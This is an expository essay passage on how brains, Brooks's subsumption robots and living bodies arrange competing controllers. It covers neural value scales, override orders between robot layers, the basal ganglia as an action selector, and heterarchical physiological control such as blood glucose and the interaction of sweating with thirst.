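They cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When later offered the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing one from the second, they tended to choose the second, which they had learned to favour in its original pair, even though its average payoff was lower. People could make the same mistake if they valued each option relative to the other in its pair, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed scale than against values as such.

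Hayden and Niv offer other explanations of the recordings. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward paired with a better one and strongly to the same reward paired with a worse one. This signal resembles the result of a comparison rather than its input. Other neurons might only identify the options. If neurons fire at a different rate for each of three options, and the rates are unrelated to value, they will still rise or fall steadily with value in one neuron out of three by chance. This explanation suits experiments with few options but is less convincing for cells that respond alike to six units of apple juice and two of grape.

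Valuable things also attract attention and prompt vigorous action, and either could raise a neuron's firing rate. These effects are hard to separate from value because researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value.

Sripada replies that methods like actor-critic still need a common currency during learning, since rewards as different as food and safety must adjust the same tendencies. He adds that the brain can use value to decide which of its systems to follow when they disagree, for example by weighing their past accuracy against their speed and effort. Similarly, people seem to learn when each shortcut is worth using.

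These replies defend the idea of a common currency somewhere in the brain, but not necessarily the idea McCulloch denied, that the brain places the options themselves on one scale at the moment of choice. Mr. S., the professor comparing three jobs, might have adopted his rule for weighing rank and salary because it was quick and usually served him well, but it would still make his preferences circular.

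### When the scale changes with the menu

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai instead attribute the 1999 result to orbitofrontal neurons adapting to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can fire between 0 and 20 times a second. If the values on offer run from 0 to 4, each unit of value adds 5 spikes a second, but if they run from 0 to 10, each unit adds only 2. A rate of 10 then means a value of 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. The same reward can therefore produce different rates in different pairs, if each pair stays on offer long enough for the neurons to adapt. Full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials.

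If the brain compared these rates without correcting for adaptation, it would treat a juice worth 2 on the narrow range as equal to a juice worth 5 on the wide one. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that changing the ranges did not shift monkeys' preferences, so the decision circuit must make the correction.

Divisive normalization also changes the scale, but the change depends on which options are present at that moment. Each neuron's response is its own input divided by a total that includes its neighbours' activity. Perkins and Rich (2025, *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*) note that earlier researchers had found this pattern in the parietal cortex and in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. In the orbitofrontal region, it was much weaker when the monkey had to take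 one particular option.

In a simple version, the firing rate for option A is

R(A) = 100 × V(A) / (1 + the sum of V over all options present)

where V is the option's underlying value. If A, B and C have values of 4, 3 and 2, the rates are:

| Options present | Rate for A | Rate for B | Rate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 37.5 | – |
| B and C | – | 50 | 33.3 |
| A and C | 57.1 | – | 28.6 |
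| All three | 40 | 30 | 20 |

A rate of 50 stands for A in the first row and for B in the second, so comparing rates from different menus does not rank the options. Within each row, however, all the rates have the same divisor, so the option with the largest underlying value always has the highest rate. This kind of normalization changes the scale from menu to menu but can never produce a circular ordering. It can make choices less reliable, because adding C narrows the gap between the rates for A and B from 12.5 to 10 while the noise may stay the same.

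Unequal normalization can produce circular preferences. Suppose C counts five times as much in A's divisor as elsewhere. When A and C appear together, A's rate falls to 400/15, or 26.7, while C's remains 28.6. C now beats A, although A still beats B and B still beats C. The option with the higher rate wins in each pair, but no single scale fits all three pairs. The worms' circular choices between odours depended on a similar one-sided effect.

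A menu-dependent firing rate is therefore compatible with a common scale. The formula even starts from fixed values on such a scale (4, 3 and 2), which some earlier stage would have to supply. Menu-dependent and menu-independent signals can also occur in the same brain area. In *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* (2021), value signals in a midbrain area that directs gaze depended on the menu just after a monkey looked at an item. Shortly before the reward, the signals for unchosen items no longer depended on it.

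### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

Perkins and Rich tested whether orbitofrontal neurons add up an option's good and bad points before comparing it with another. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. A separate bar showed each attribute, and the bar's colour indicated whether a taller bar meant more or less of it. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two drinks used opposite codes for the same attribute, but not when the two bars for a single drink used opposite codes. This suggests they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

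Recordings from 322 neurons supported the same conclusion. At any moment, only about 10% of the neurons responded to both attributes of the chosen drink in the same direction, as a signal of its overall value should, while 20–30% responded to a single attribute. When a monkey looked at the bar for one attribute, neurons tended to fire more if that attribute was good and less if the matching attribute of the other drink was good.

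These results seriously challenge the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex compares overall values. They challenge the idea of a common scale less, because a rule that weighted the two attributes and added them fitted the monkeys' choices well. Suppose each step of sweetness counts 2 and each step of probability counts 1. A drink with sweetness 4 and probability 2 then scores 10, and a drink with sweetness 2 and probability 5 scores 9. Comparing the attributes separately also puts the first drink ahead by 1, because it leads by 4 on sweetness and trails by 3 on probability. The weights act as an exchange rate between the attributes. Preferences can become circular only if differences do not count in proportion to their size, as when Tversky's students paid little attention to small differences in the chance of winning.

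Other recent experiments favour a single quantity, though in different parts of the brain. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, ranked three gambles by two monkeys' preferences and mixed the best and worst until the monkeys liked the mixture as much as the middle one. Amygdala neurons responded to cues for probability and amount in line with each monkey's preferences, and responded equally to options the monkey liked equally. They did so even in a task without choices, which makes it harder to explain the signal as the result of a comparison.

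*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) describes electrical stimulation at 56 sites while monkeys decided whether to accept an object. Stimulation made acceptance more likely at some sites and less likely at others, especially for objects of intermediate value. It could have done this by changing the object's value to the monkey or by changing the monkey's readiness to release the button, since either change should matter most when the monkey is undecided.

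Hayden and Niv also objected that neurons in the frontal cortex seldom encode just one variable. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, addressed part of this objection in mice. Their earlier work had assumed one variable per neuron and traced the comparison of values to a deep layer of the cortex. When they dropped the assumption, they found the same organisation of layers.

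### What would settle the dispute

The evidence for a single scale is good when monkeys choose among a few familiar rewards, but it does not show that every choice depends on one. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, which they believed no one had carried out. If neurons encode value, an unfamiliar combination of two 0.1 ml juice offers should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml. If neurons instead encode the identity of each offer, there is no reason to expect the responses to match, because the monkey has never seen the combination. But a neuron that encoded only the volume of juice would also pass this test. A better test would combine different goods, such as juice and a picture, and compare the response to the combination with the response to an amount of juice the monkey likes equally.

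Another approach would be to record neural activity in an animal that consistently chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the signal for each option stayed the same in every pair, those signals could not be determining the choices. If the signals changed so that the chosen option always had the larger one, the brain would have a separate scale for each pair rather than a single scale for all the options.

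Stimulation could also distinguish a scale from McCulloch's ring of inhibition. If the brain uses a scale, adding the equivalent of one unit of apple juice to an option's value should make it that much more attractive against every alternative. Strengthening a single inhibitory link in the ring should affect the choice between only one pair of options.

### A scale does not separate ends from means

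Even if the brain put all choices on a common scale, that scale would reveal only the choice order, not which things serve others. Suppose pressing a lever gives a monkey four drops of juice half the time and nothing otherwise. If the monkey values juice in proportion to its amount and does not mind risk, the lever is worth the same as two certain drops, and a neuron that encodes value should respond equally to both. The neuron's response therefore cannot show that the monkey presses the lever for the sake of the juice. An experimenter could show this by letting the monkey drink its fill, after which the lever should lose its appeal as well.

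A common scale does not imply a single ultimate aim either. In the learning models that Sripada describes, an animal has several intrinsic aims, such as nourishment and safety, each with its own weight. The weights let it trade food against safety without seeking either for the sake of the other or for the sake of the weighted total. Even if Cabanac was right that animals compare their options by pleasure, it would not follow that they eat and keep warm only for pleasure, just as a shopper can compare groceries by price without buying them for the sake of money.

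## In Brooks's robots, does the layer that overrides the others hold the higher goal?

Researchers usually have to infer from experiments which of an animal's circuits can override which. A robot's builder specifies these links, so robots are useful for checking whether the override order matches the order of goals. The best-known case is the robots Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s at the MIT laboratory where Minsky and Papert had adopted McCulloch's term "heterarchy". In his early robots, the two orders differ. The exploring layer can override the wandering layer, but the robot doesn't wander in order to explore. Part of the oldest layer, which prevents collisions, can also stop the robot regardless of commands from the newer layers.

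### Layers, modules and wires

Most mobile robots of the time sensed the world, built a model of it, planned, and then carried out the plan. They could not run until every stage was built. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the work by task instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, and level 2 explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned five more levels, from map-making up to reasoning about how objects behave.

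Brooks built level 0 as a complete controller, debugged it, and never altered it again. He then added level 1, which can read level 0's signals and replace some of them, while level 0 keeps running as before. He called this a subsumption architecture because a newer level can subsume the role of an older one. If the newer level fails to produce a signal in time, the older one still produces sensible results.

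Each layer consists of modules, and each module is a finite state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a short list of states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules share no memory and send messages to each other along wires. An input holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

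A newer layer can interfere with an older one in two ways:

- **Suppression** acts at a module's input. A message on the suppressing wire blocks the usual signal for a set time and takes its place.
- **Inhibition** acts at a module's output. A message on the inhibiting wire blocks whatever the module sends for a set time and puts nothing in its place.

### A detour round a person

In the 1985 memo, Brooks tested the design on a simulated robot. The 1986 journal version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* adds a real robot, about 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonars.

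In level 0, a module called Feelforce treats each object the sonars detect as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and sums these forces. If the total is large, the Runaway module sends a command to Turn. Turn rotates the robot, then passes the command to Forward, which drives it ahead. Separately, Collide sends a halt message whenever something is directly in front of the robot.

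Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which bends that heading away from obstacles. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. In level 2, Whenlook starts a search for open space, and Pathplan steers the robot towards whatever the search finds. Brooks had planned to use cameras for the search but had not finished that module, so he used a sonar-based substitute, which usually picked the most distant point in the room.

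Suppose that the robot sets off across a room and a person steps in front of it.

| Moment | Activity in the layers | What reaches the motors |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has been idle for a few seconds | Whenlook inhibits Wander and starts the search | Nothing, unless something comes close enough to trigger Runaway |
| The search finds open space | Pathplan's heading suppresses Wander's at the input to Avoid | Pathplan's heading, as adjusted by Avoid |
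| A person steps into the robot's path | Collide detects an object dead ahead | Collide's halt |
| The robot has stopped | Pathplan sends a heading for the rest of the trip, and Avoid adds the push from the person | A heading that leads round the person |
| The robot is close to its destination | Pathplan stops sending, so Wander's headings get through again | Wander's heading, as adjusted by Avoid |

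Turn ignores all new commands while the robot is moving, so only Collide's halt message, which comes from the lowest layer, can change a movement before it ends.

Avoid adds arrows that represent pulls and pushes on the robot. Suppose, with strengths invented for this example, that the destination pulls with 1 unit and a person d metres away, standing 30° to the right of the robot's path, pushes with 1/d² units. At 2 metres the push is 0.25, and the combined arrow points 9° to the left of the destination. At 1 metre the push is 1, and the arrow points 75° to the left. If the person stands directly in the path at 1 metre, the pull and push cancel, so Avoid issues no command and the robot stands still.

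The real robot got stuck in the same way when faulty sonar readings led it to choose a destination behind a wall. Whenlook then detected that it was idle and started a new search. When people walked in front of the robot, it detoured and still reached its original destination. It ran for some hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly".

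### Building, overriding and serving

"Higher" has its own meaning in Brooks's scheme. A higher level of competence is a more specific class of behavior, so a robot that explores without hitting things is doing something narrower than one that merely doesn't hit things. That is also the order in which he built the layers. It matches neither the override order nor the means-end order:

| | Exploring and wandering | Exploring and avoiding |
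|---|---|---|
| Built later | Exploring | Exploring |
| Can override the other | Exploring, which can block or replace Wander's heading | Each in part: a trip to a destination displaces Runaway's command, but Collide can halt the trip |
| Is sought for the sake of the other | Neither | Avoiding, since a robot that crashes doesn't arrive |

The builder can also let earlier layers override later ones. In a simulated Mars explorer designed by Luc Steels, which Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) describe in their lecture slides, the lowest layer is again obstacle avoidance, but it has the highest priority. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) added a third kind of junction, called "defaulting". The older wire's message gets through whenever both wires carry one, so a builder can add a layer that doesn't override any existing layer.

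The same six-legged robot has layers that set references without overriding anything. For each leg, one module holds the position that a motor should reach. When the robot follows a passing person, a steering module changes how far back the legs on one side swing to turn the robot. The steering module is above the leg modules in the reference-setting order, but it never blocks their output.

### Whose ends are they?

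With only level 0 running, the 1986 robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway. All it did was avoid things, so if it had an end, that end was avoidance. After Brooks added level 2, avoidance also served as a means of crossing the room. He had not changed level 0, so whether avoidance is an end or a means cannot depend on level 0 alone.

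A test like the one with the monkey and its lever, where the means should lose its appeal when the end does, gives a similar result. Disconnecting level 2 leaves the robot's avoidance exactly as strong as before, so as far as the wiring goes, the robot does not avoid things for the sake of exploring. This does not show that avoidance is a terminal end, because a thermostat's setting would pass the same test. The modules have references, but the reason for combining them is Brooks's. Level 2 contains at least one exception. Whenlook keeps the robot from wandering off so that it can take pictures, and only when a search is due, so the wiring does link this means to its end.

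Brooks's later writing mostly supports this reading. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he describes a robot as a set of "independent and parallel activity producers". The same paper, as quoted in the blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013), adds that only an observer attributes central control to the robot, which has "no central purposeful locus of control". A historical review also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him as rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine". In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks judges whether a robot is doing its job by its designer's long-term goals for it. Similarly, Connell says in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* that his robot's "only goal" is to collect empty soda cans, but over 40 independent behaviors running on 24 processors control it.

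However, the claim about explicit goals is too strong for the 1986 robot. Pathplan receives an angle to turn and a distance to travel, which Brooks calls a goal. It compares this goal with a running total of the robot's movements and stops when the difference is small, so the goal is a reference in the full sense. The robot has no record, though, of why it should go there.

### Is the 1986 design a heterarchy?

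Every suppressing or inhibiting wire that Brooks describes between layers runs from a newer layer to an older one. These wires run from level 2 to Wander's signals and from Avoid to Runaway's. Following them never leads back to the starting layer, so the arrangement is not a heterarchy of McCulloch's kind. If these wires were the only way one layer could override another, the layers would form a hierarchy with exploring at the top.

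Collide complicates this because its halt, though an ordinary message, cuts short a movement that any layer may have ordered, and Brooks mentions no wire that can block it. If we compare whole layers, level 1 overrides level 0 and level 0 overrides level 1, which looks like a circle. The circle disappears when we name each controller separately, as with the temperature and carbon dioxide limits in the cow barn. Avoid overrides Runaway, and Collide overrides Avoid. "Avoiding objects" covers both Runaway, at the bottom of the override order, and Collide, which has nothing above it.

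Collide is not at the top of the whole system either, because it cannot stop the robot from turning on the spot or prevent Whenlook from inhibiting Wander. The modules therefore form a heterarchy only in the weaker sense that no module can override all the others.

Influence does run in circles, as it did in Minsky and Papert's vision programs. Pathplan's heading moves the robot, which changes the sonar readings, and these change what Avoid does with the next heading. The distance travelled goes back to Pathplan. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, point out that modules with no wire between them can affect each other through the world. This feedback gives Avoid no power to block Pathplan's output, so it creates no cycle in the override order, although some neuroscientists take feedback between higher and lower levels as a sign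 of heterarchy.

### When two modules can silence each other

Brooks's wiring rules would allow two modules to inhibit each other, and the result would depend on where the inhibiting wires begin. If each module sends its inhibition even while its own output is blocked, both can end up silent, like McCulloch's six-neuron net with all three options present. If only unblocked messages can inhibit, the module that sends first keeps control as long as it repeats its message often enough.

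How long an overriding message blocks other messages depends on the version. In the 1986 design, one message could hold a wire for a long preset time. In the 1989 walking robot, the hold lasts two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so another source can take over the wire about 0.08 seconds after the last overriding message.

Such a pair is a cycle in the override order, since each module can block the other. Whichever module starts first takes control, so the choice depends on history. This is not a circular preference, which takes at least three options.

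Brooks's six-legged robot Attila used mutual inhibition to walk. Its program had a "virtual leg" module for each leg. Following a model of the stick insect, these modules inhibited and excited each other's forward and backward strokes, which produced the walking rhythm. Attila shows that a working robot can contain cycles of mutual inhibition, but the strokes all serve one activity, like the phases of a sea slug's swallow, rather than rival goals.

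The cycle also ran on top of a one-way scheme. Brooks programmed Attila in his Behavior Language, and *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* explains that the computer translates this language into subsumption networks with fixed priorities. Attila's control is therefore circular at the level of the virtual legs but not at the level of the wires that implement them.

### Is overriding enough?

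In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat argues that subsumption gives a builder only one way to combine modules, letting one wire override another. Early subsumption robots moved around a laboratory much faster than robots that planned every step. Progress then seemed to stop with Herbert, Connell's can-collecting robot. Gat found no record of Herbert ever retrieving a can from start to finish without a mistake, and no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

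Gat suggests that Brooks's method cannot manage complexity, and quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley. Hartley found that a small change to an old layer could force a redesign of the whole controller, because newer layers interfere with the internal workings of older ones. Hartley also found that calling one behavior higher than another was sometimes artificial, and that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels".

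That last complaint counts against a rule that newer layers always override older ones, but Brooks's robots did not strictly follow that rule. In 1986, Collide's halt already stopped movements ordered by newer layers, and in 1989 the defaulting junction let an older wire take priority. The complaint about redesign is harder to answer. Brooks conceded that he had no tools for predicting what conflicts would arise from combining behaviors, and that he did not know how well his methods would scale.

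Gat prefers layers that give advice. On the small robots Tooth and Rocky III, newer layers supplied input to older ones instead of replacing their results. Both robots reliably fetched small objects over dozens of trials. Gat acknowledges that the comparison with Herbert is not quite fair, because Herbert had the harder job of finding cans by vision. The distinction between advising and overriding is also not sharp, since Pathplan overrides Wander but only advises Avoid, which can change Pathplan's heading to get around a person. This detour is possible because the exploring layer sets a direction without controlling the wheels directly.

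Giving Tooth or Rocky III a new task meant rewriting the program. Several groups solved this problem at about the same time with three components: fast control loops, a sequencer that chooses which loops to run, and a slow planner. Diagrams usually put the planner at the top, but in ATLANTIS, Gat's version, the sequencer controls the planner. So even in this design, the component that plans furthest ahead does not control the others.

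Another weakness of the 1986 design was what Brooks called its "almost fixed priority scheme". In his example of a robot inspecting railway tracks, getting off the tracks becomes more important than inspection when a train comes.

On the robot Attila, Brooks let priorities vary with an artificial version of hormones. Events raise the level of a condition such as "panic" on a scale from 0 to 15, and these levels determine which behaviors are active. By default, a level falls by one unit every 12 seconds, so a condition at its maximum takes three minutes to fade. After a stretch of rough ground, a touch on the whisker was much more likely to make the robot "fearful". Which behavior overrides which therefore depends on the robot's state, just as a walker's choices depend on how thirsty the walker is.

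### Layers in the vertebrate brain

Prescott and colleagues compare subsumption with the brains of vertebrates, and others have since extended the comparison to the fly. Their main example is how a rat defends itself. The spinal cord pulls a paw away from something hot. The hindbrain makes the rat startle at a sudden noise, and the midbrain organizes freezing, flight and attack. Above these, the amygdala learns which harmless signals predict danger, and the frontal cortex can suppress the learned fear.

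In the brain, as in Brooks's robots, the lower levels still work when the higher ones are damaged. In one experiment, animals learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock. The researchers then stopped the shocks, and the fear faded over several weeks. When they damaged part of the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. The cortex had apparently been suppressing the fear without erasing it.

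Here both layers help the rat avoid harm, so the overriding layer does not have a higher goal than the other. The cortex has the more recent information that the tone no longer predicts a shock, and this is a good enough reason for its signal to override the other layer's.

The parallel between the brain and Brooks's robots has limits. Brooks left old layers untouched, whereas evolution has reorganized old parts of the brain considerably. Fixed links between layers are also poorly suited to conflicts between goals such as feeding and fleeing, whose circuits are spread across the brain and need the same muscles. Prescott and colleagues propose a central selector for these conflicts.

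### A selector without a goal

Competitors can settle conflicts without a central switch if each one inhibits every other. This takes n(n − 1) links for n competitors, whereas a central switch takes 2n, with one link to and one from each competitor. Both arrangements need six links for three competitors, but for ten, mutual inhibition needs 90 and a central switch needs 20. Adding an eleventh competitor takes 20 more links without the switch and two with it. This difference matters in a large brain because long connections require a lot of resources.

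Prescott and colleagues argue that the switch is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In their account, these structures constantly inhibit the circuits that produce movement. Each system that could move the body sends the basal ganglia a copy of its activity, which serves as a bid. Other inputs about the animal's needs and surroundings strengthen some bids and weaken others. The strongest bid suppresses the neurons that inhibit its own movement circuit, so that movement goes ahead, while other pathways maintain or increase the inhibition of competing circuits.

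A good selector should switch cleanly when one bid is slightly ahead, and keep the losers from disturbing the winner's movement. It may also help to let the winner stay in control with a somewhat weaker bid than it needed to win. Otherwise a hungry and thirsty animal might take one bite, feel slightly less hungry, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back.

Experiments that interfere with the switch support the account. When researchers blocked the basal ganglia's output to a midbrain area that directs orienting movements, rats could still find and bite an object moving among their whiskers, with normal coordination. But they could not stop themselves from turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they never got used to the touch. The circuit that carries out the movement is evidently separate from the one that controls whether it happens.

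Lesions that left the brake permanently on had the opposite effect. For about a day, the animals made no spontaneous movements in response to their surroundings, and researchers had to feed them by tube. Later they walked, explored and ate again, but they would often walk into a corner and stand there for a long time, stepping and moving their heads. Prescott and colleagues compare them to a behavior-based robot stuck in a corner, alternately turning left and right. The recovery shows that a brain can produce a fair amount of sensible behavior without a working selector, so the basal ganglia cannot be its only means of settling conflicts.

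*Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reports that some robot designers reject any hierarchy in a controller because it creates bottlenecks and slow, staged responses. A selector of this kind avoids part of that problem because the competing systems all keep working at once, and the selector only determines which of them control movement, without planning the movements itself.

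A selector such as the basal ganglia is something like the top of the override order, since it can hold back any voluntary movement, but it does not hold a highest goal. It selects between food and safety only by the strength of their bids, and eating and fleeing do not serve some further goal of the selector. Prescott and colleagues suggest that the bids may be comparable amounts of one "common currency". If they are, and each bid keeps its strength whatever it competes with, the animal's choices also lie on a common scale, though the option at the top of that scale would change from hour to hour.

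The top of the override order may not be a single switch. Prescott and colleagues describe the basal ganglia as an array of similar switches. Some may choose between whole activities, such as feeding and fleeing, and others between uses of particular muscles. Inside the striatum, where the competing signals arrive, neighbouring neurons probably do part of the selection by inhibiting each other over distances of about half a millimetre. If so, the brain's central selector contains small networks in which no neuron ranks above the others.

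## How do living bodies arrange their controllers?

Unlike Brooks's robots, living bodies had no designer to choose which parts could override which. Evolution added their controllers over billions of years. The philosophers of biology William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argue that the result is a heterarchy, in which no controller is in charge of all the others. The evidence for this is good. It is harder to show that controllers act on each other in cycles, but the controllers of body temperature and water balance are a fairly clear case.

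### Production and control

Bechtel and Bich divide an organism's mechanisms into two kinds. A production mechanism does the basic work of living, such as digesting food, building proteins or swimming. A control mechanism measures something inside or outside the organism and then changes how another mechanism works.

A controller works by acting on a "flexible constraint". A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays the same while the process runs, as a pipe channels water. A pipe is a fixed constraint and a valve is a flexible one. Turning the valve takes much less energy than pumping the water.

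The bacterium *E. coli* swims with five to ten rotating filaments. When all their motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward. If one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. Receptors in the cell's membrane detect nutrients and toxins, and their signals determine how much of a protein is ready to bind to the motors and make them turn clockwise. The motors and filaments are the production mechanism, and the receptors and signalling proteins are the control mechanism.

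This idea of control covers more than control loops. In *Control Mechanisms*, Bich and Bechtel (2022) argue that a controller changes how a mechanism operates and need not hold anything at a reference value. They reject Powers's view that control means correcting errors in a variable.

In *E. coli*, for example, two proteins control the genes for digesting lactose. One blocks the genes unless lactose is present, and the other helps activate them when glucose, a better fuel, is absent. The cell therefore makes the enzymes only when it has lactose and lacks glucose. The two signals combine at the genes themselves, without a third controller, and neither protein controls the other.

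Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, give three features of a heterarchy. It may have more controllers than mechanisms for them to control. Even at the highest level, several controllers work fairly independently. Controllers also often form cycles, in which two controllers act on each other. Of these features, only the cycles rule out a ranking.

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee set a stricter standard in 1991. According to Bechtel and Bich, he reserved the word "heterarchy" for networks in which many parts share the causal work, the links do not rank those parts, and no single local link matters more than the rest. The lactose system does not meet this standard because its proteins rank above its genes. A network meets it only if its links run in cycles.

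### Adding controllers one at a time

Bechtel and Bich argue that we should expect evolution to produce heterarchies. They compare evolution to a programmer who patches a working program. A new controller that affects only a few parts is less likely to cause serious trouble than a redesign. It can also reuse existing parts, for example by connecting an old sensor to a new effector. If the organism still survives and reproduces, its descendants can inherit the addition. Nothing in this process requires a new controller to be subordinate to an existing one.

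Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, add that a pyramid of control would be fragile. Its top controller would have to gather and process enough information to direct everything else, and the whole organism would depend on how well it did so.

Piecemeal evolution explains the lack of a single top controller better than it explains cycles. Brooks also added controllers one at a time, and the overriding wires between his layers ran only from newer to older. If every new controller acts only on older parts, no cycle can form, however many are added. But several controllers can easily end up at the top, because two recent additions may act on different parts and have nothing above them.

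For a cycle to form, an older controller must also come to act on a newer one. This is plausible in bodies that use chemical signals, since a cell that gains a receptor for a hormone can begin to respond to it. But whether this has happened has to be checked separately for each system.

Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have no neurons, but many of them have a chemical clock. In *Synechococcus elongatus*, a protein called KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a fixed sequence that takes about 24 hours. Through other proteins, the clock increases the activity of about 170 genes at the appropriate time of day.

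The clock has wide influence, but it is not the cell's top controller. Chemical changes that follow the end of photosynthesis at dusk reset it, and other controllers adjust gene activity to nutrients and toxins. The 170 genes that the clock controls also include those for KaiC and another of its own proteins, which help to determine how much clock protein the cell contains.

### Blood glucose

Mammals need a steady supply of glucose in the blood, especially for the brain, whether or not they have just eaten. *Autonomy and Heterarchy* (Bich and Bechtel, 2026) uses the regulation of this supply as its main example of heterarchical control. *Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020) describes the parts of the regulatory system in detail.

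After a meal, the liver and muscles store glucose as glycogen. During a fast, the liver breaks glycogen down and also makes new glucose from other molecules. These processes can absorb small disturbances without a controller, because extra glucose speeds up storage and accumulating glycogen slows it down. Meals and exercise cause larger changes, which require a controller.

| Controller | What it measures | What it changes |
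|---|---|---|
| Beta cells in the pancreas | Their own energy supply, which rises with blood glucose | They release insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose, promotes storage and restrains the alpha cells |
| Alpha cells in the pancreas | Their own energy supply, which falls with blood glucose | They release glucagon, which makes the liver release glucose |
| Nervous system | The sight or smell of food, among other things | It prompts the beta cells to release insulin before any glucose arrives |
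| Small intestine | Nutrients in the gut | It releases hormones that act on the pancreas |

Beta cells sense glucose indirectly, by burning the glucose that enters them. This raises their level of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The extra ATP closes potassium channels in the cell membrane, which changes the voltage across the membrane and opens calcium channels. The cell then releases stored insulin. Because this process depends on the cell's internal state, nerves and other hormones can also influence it.

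Type 1 diabetes shows how much one controller can depend on another. The disease destroys beta cells, so blood glucose rises. Alpha cells then release more glucagon, although they would release less if they responded only to low glucose. This happens partly because insulin from neighbouring beta cells no longer restrains them. The extra glucagon makes the liver add glucose to blood that already has too much. Prolonged high glucose can also raise glucagon on its own, as it did in experiments on healthy animals.

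Bich, Mossio and Soto call the system that regulates blood glucose a hierarchy. Its first-order parts, such as liver enzymes, process glucose. Insulin and glucagon are second-order controllers because they act on those parts. The nervous system and gut are third-order because they act on the release of insulin and glucagon. Six years later, Bich and Bechtel used the same system as an example of heterarchy.

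Both descriptions can be right if "hierarchy" means only that some controllers act on others. If a hierarchy must also have a single top, the 2020 description does not qualify, because it places neither the nervous system nor the gut above the other. Insulin also appears at two levels, as a second-order controller of muscle and a third-order controller of alpha cells. As in the cow barn, it helps to name each role separately before looking for a circle.

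There is a cycle here as well, though a weak one. Insulin from the beta cells restrains the alpha cells, and glucagon from the alpha cells directly stimulates the beta cells to release insulin. The alpha cells also affect the beta cells through blood glucose, much as Brooks's modules affected each other through the world, but that alone would not count as control of one by the other.

### Sweat and thirst

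The control loops for body temperature and water balance come closer to a cycle in the reference-setting order, in which each loop shifts the other's reference. The water loop responds to the concentration of dissolved particles in the body's fluids, which Sudbury and colleagues (2010) put at about 300 milliosmoles per kilogram. When the concentration rises, the animal drinks and its brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. The temperature loop responds to heat by triggering sweating and widening blood vessels in the skin.

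The loops would interfere with each other even if they weren't connected, because sweating uses up water and so concentrates the blood. That is a side effect, like the barn fan's cooling of the cows. A shift in reference happens only when one loop's measurement changes the point at which the other starts to act.

Dehydration changes that point for sweating. *A Multi-Segmented Human Bioheat Model for Asymmetric High Temperature Environments* uses an equation that Montain and colleagues proposed. Without the terms for skin temperature, it is

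S = (0.2898 − 0.068D)(T − 37 − 0.06D)

where S is sweat in kilograms per hour, T is the temperature deep in the head in °C, and D is the water lost as a percentage of body weight. The equation applies once T is above the threshold, 37 + 0.06D.

| Water lost | Sweating starts at | Extra sweat per degree (kg per hour) | Sweat at 38 °C (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.00 °C | 0.290 | 0.290 |
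| 1% | 37.06 °C | 0.222 | 0.208 |
| 2% | 37.12 °C | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 3% | 37.18 °C | 0.086 | 0.070 |

For a 70 kg person, a 2% loss is 1.4 kg of water, and it cuts sweating at 38 °C by slightly more than half. The higher threshold alone would reduce sweating by 12%, and the lower sensitivity alone by 47%. Dehydration therefore shifts the reference of the temperature loop, but it mainly weakens the loop's response.

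Experiments with salt show that concentrated blood can have this effect without a loss of water. In *Hypothalamic thermal stimulation modulates vasopressin release in hyperosmotically stimulated rabbits*, infusing rabbits with a strong salt solution raised the concentration of their blood plasma from 283 to 312 milliosmoles per kilogram. Their breathing rate and evaporative water loss both fell by 60%, their rectal temperature rose by 0.4 °C, and their vasopressin rose from 6 to 16 picograms per millilitre. *Osmoreceptors do not exhibit a sex‐dependent modulation of forearm skin blood flow* reports that in people, raising the blood's concentration caused sweating and the widening of skin vessels to start at a higher body temperature, and that the shift was about the same in women and men.

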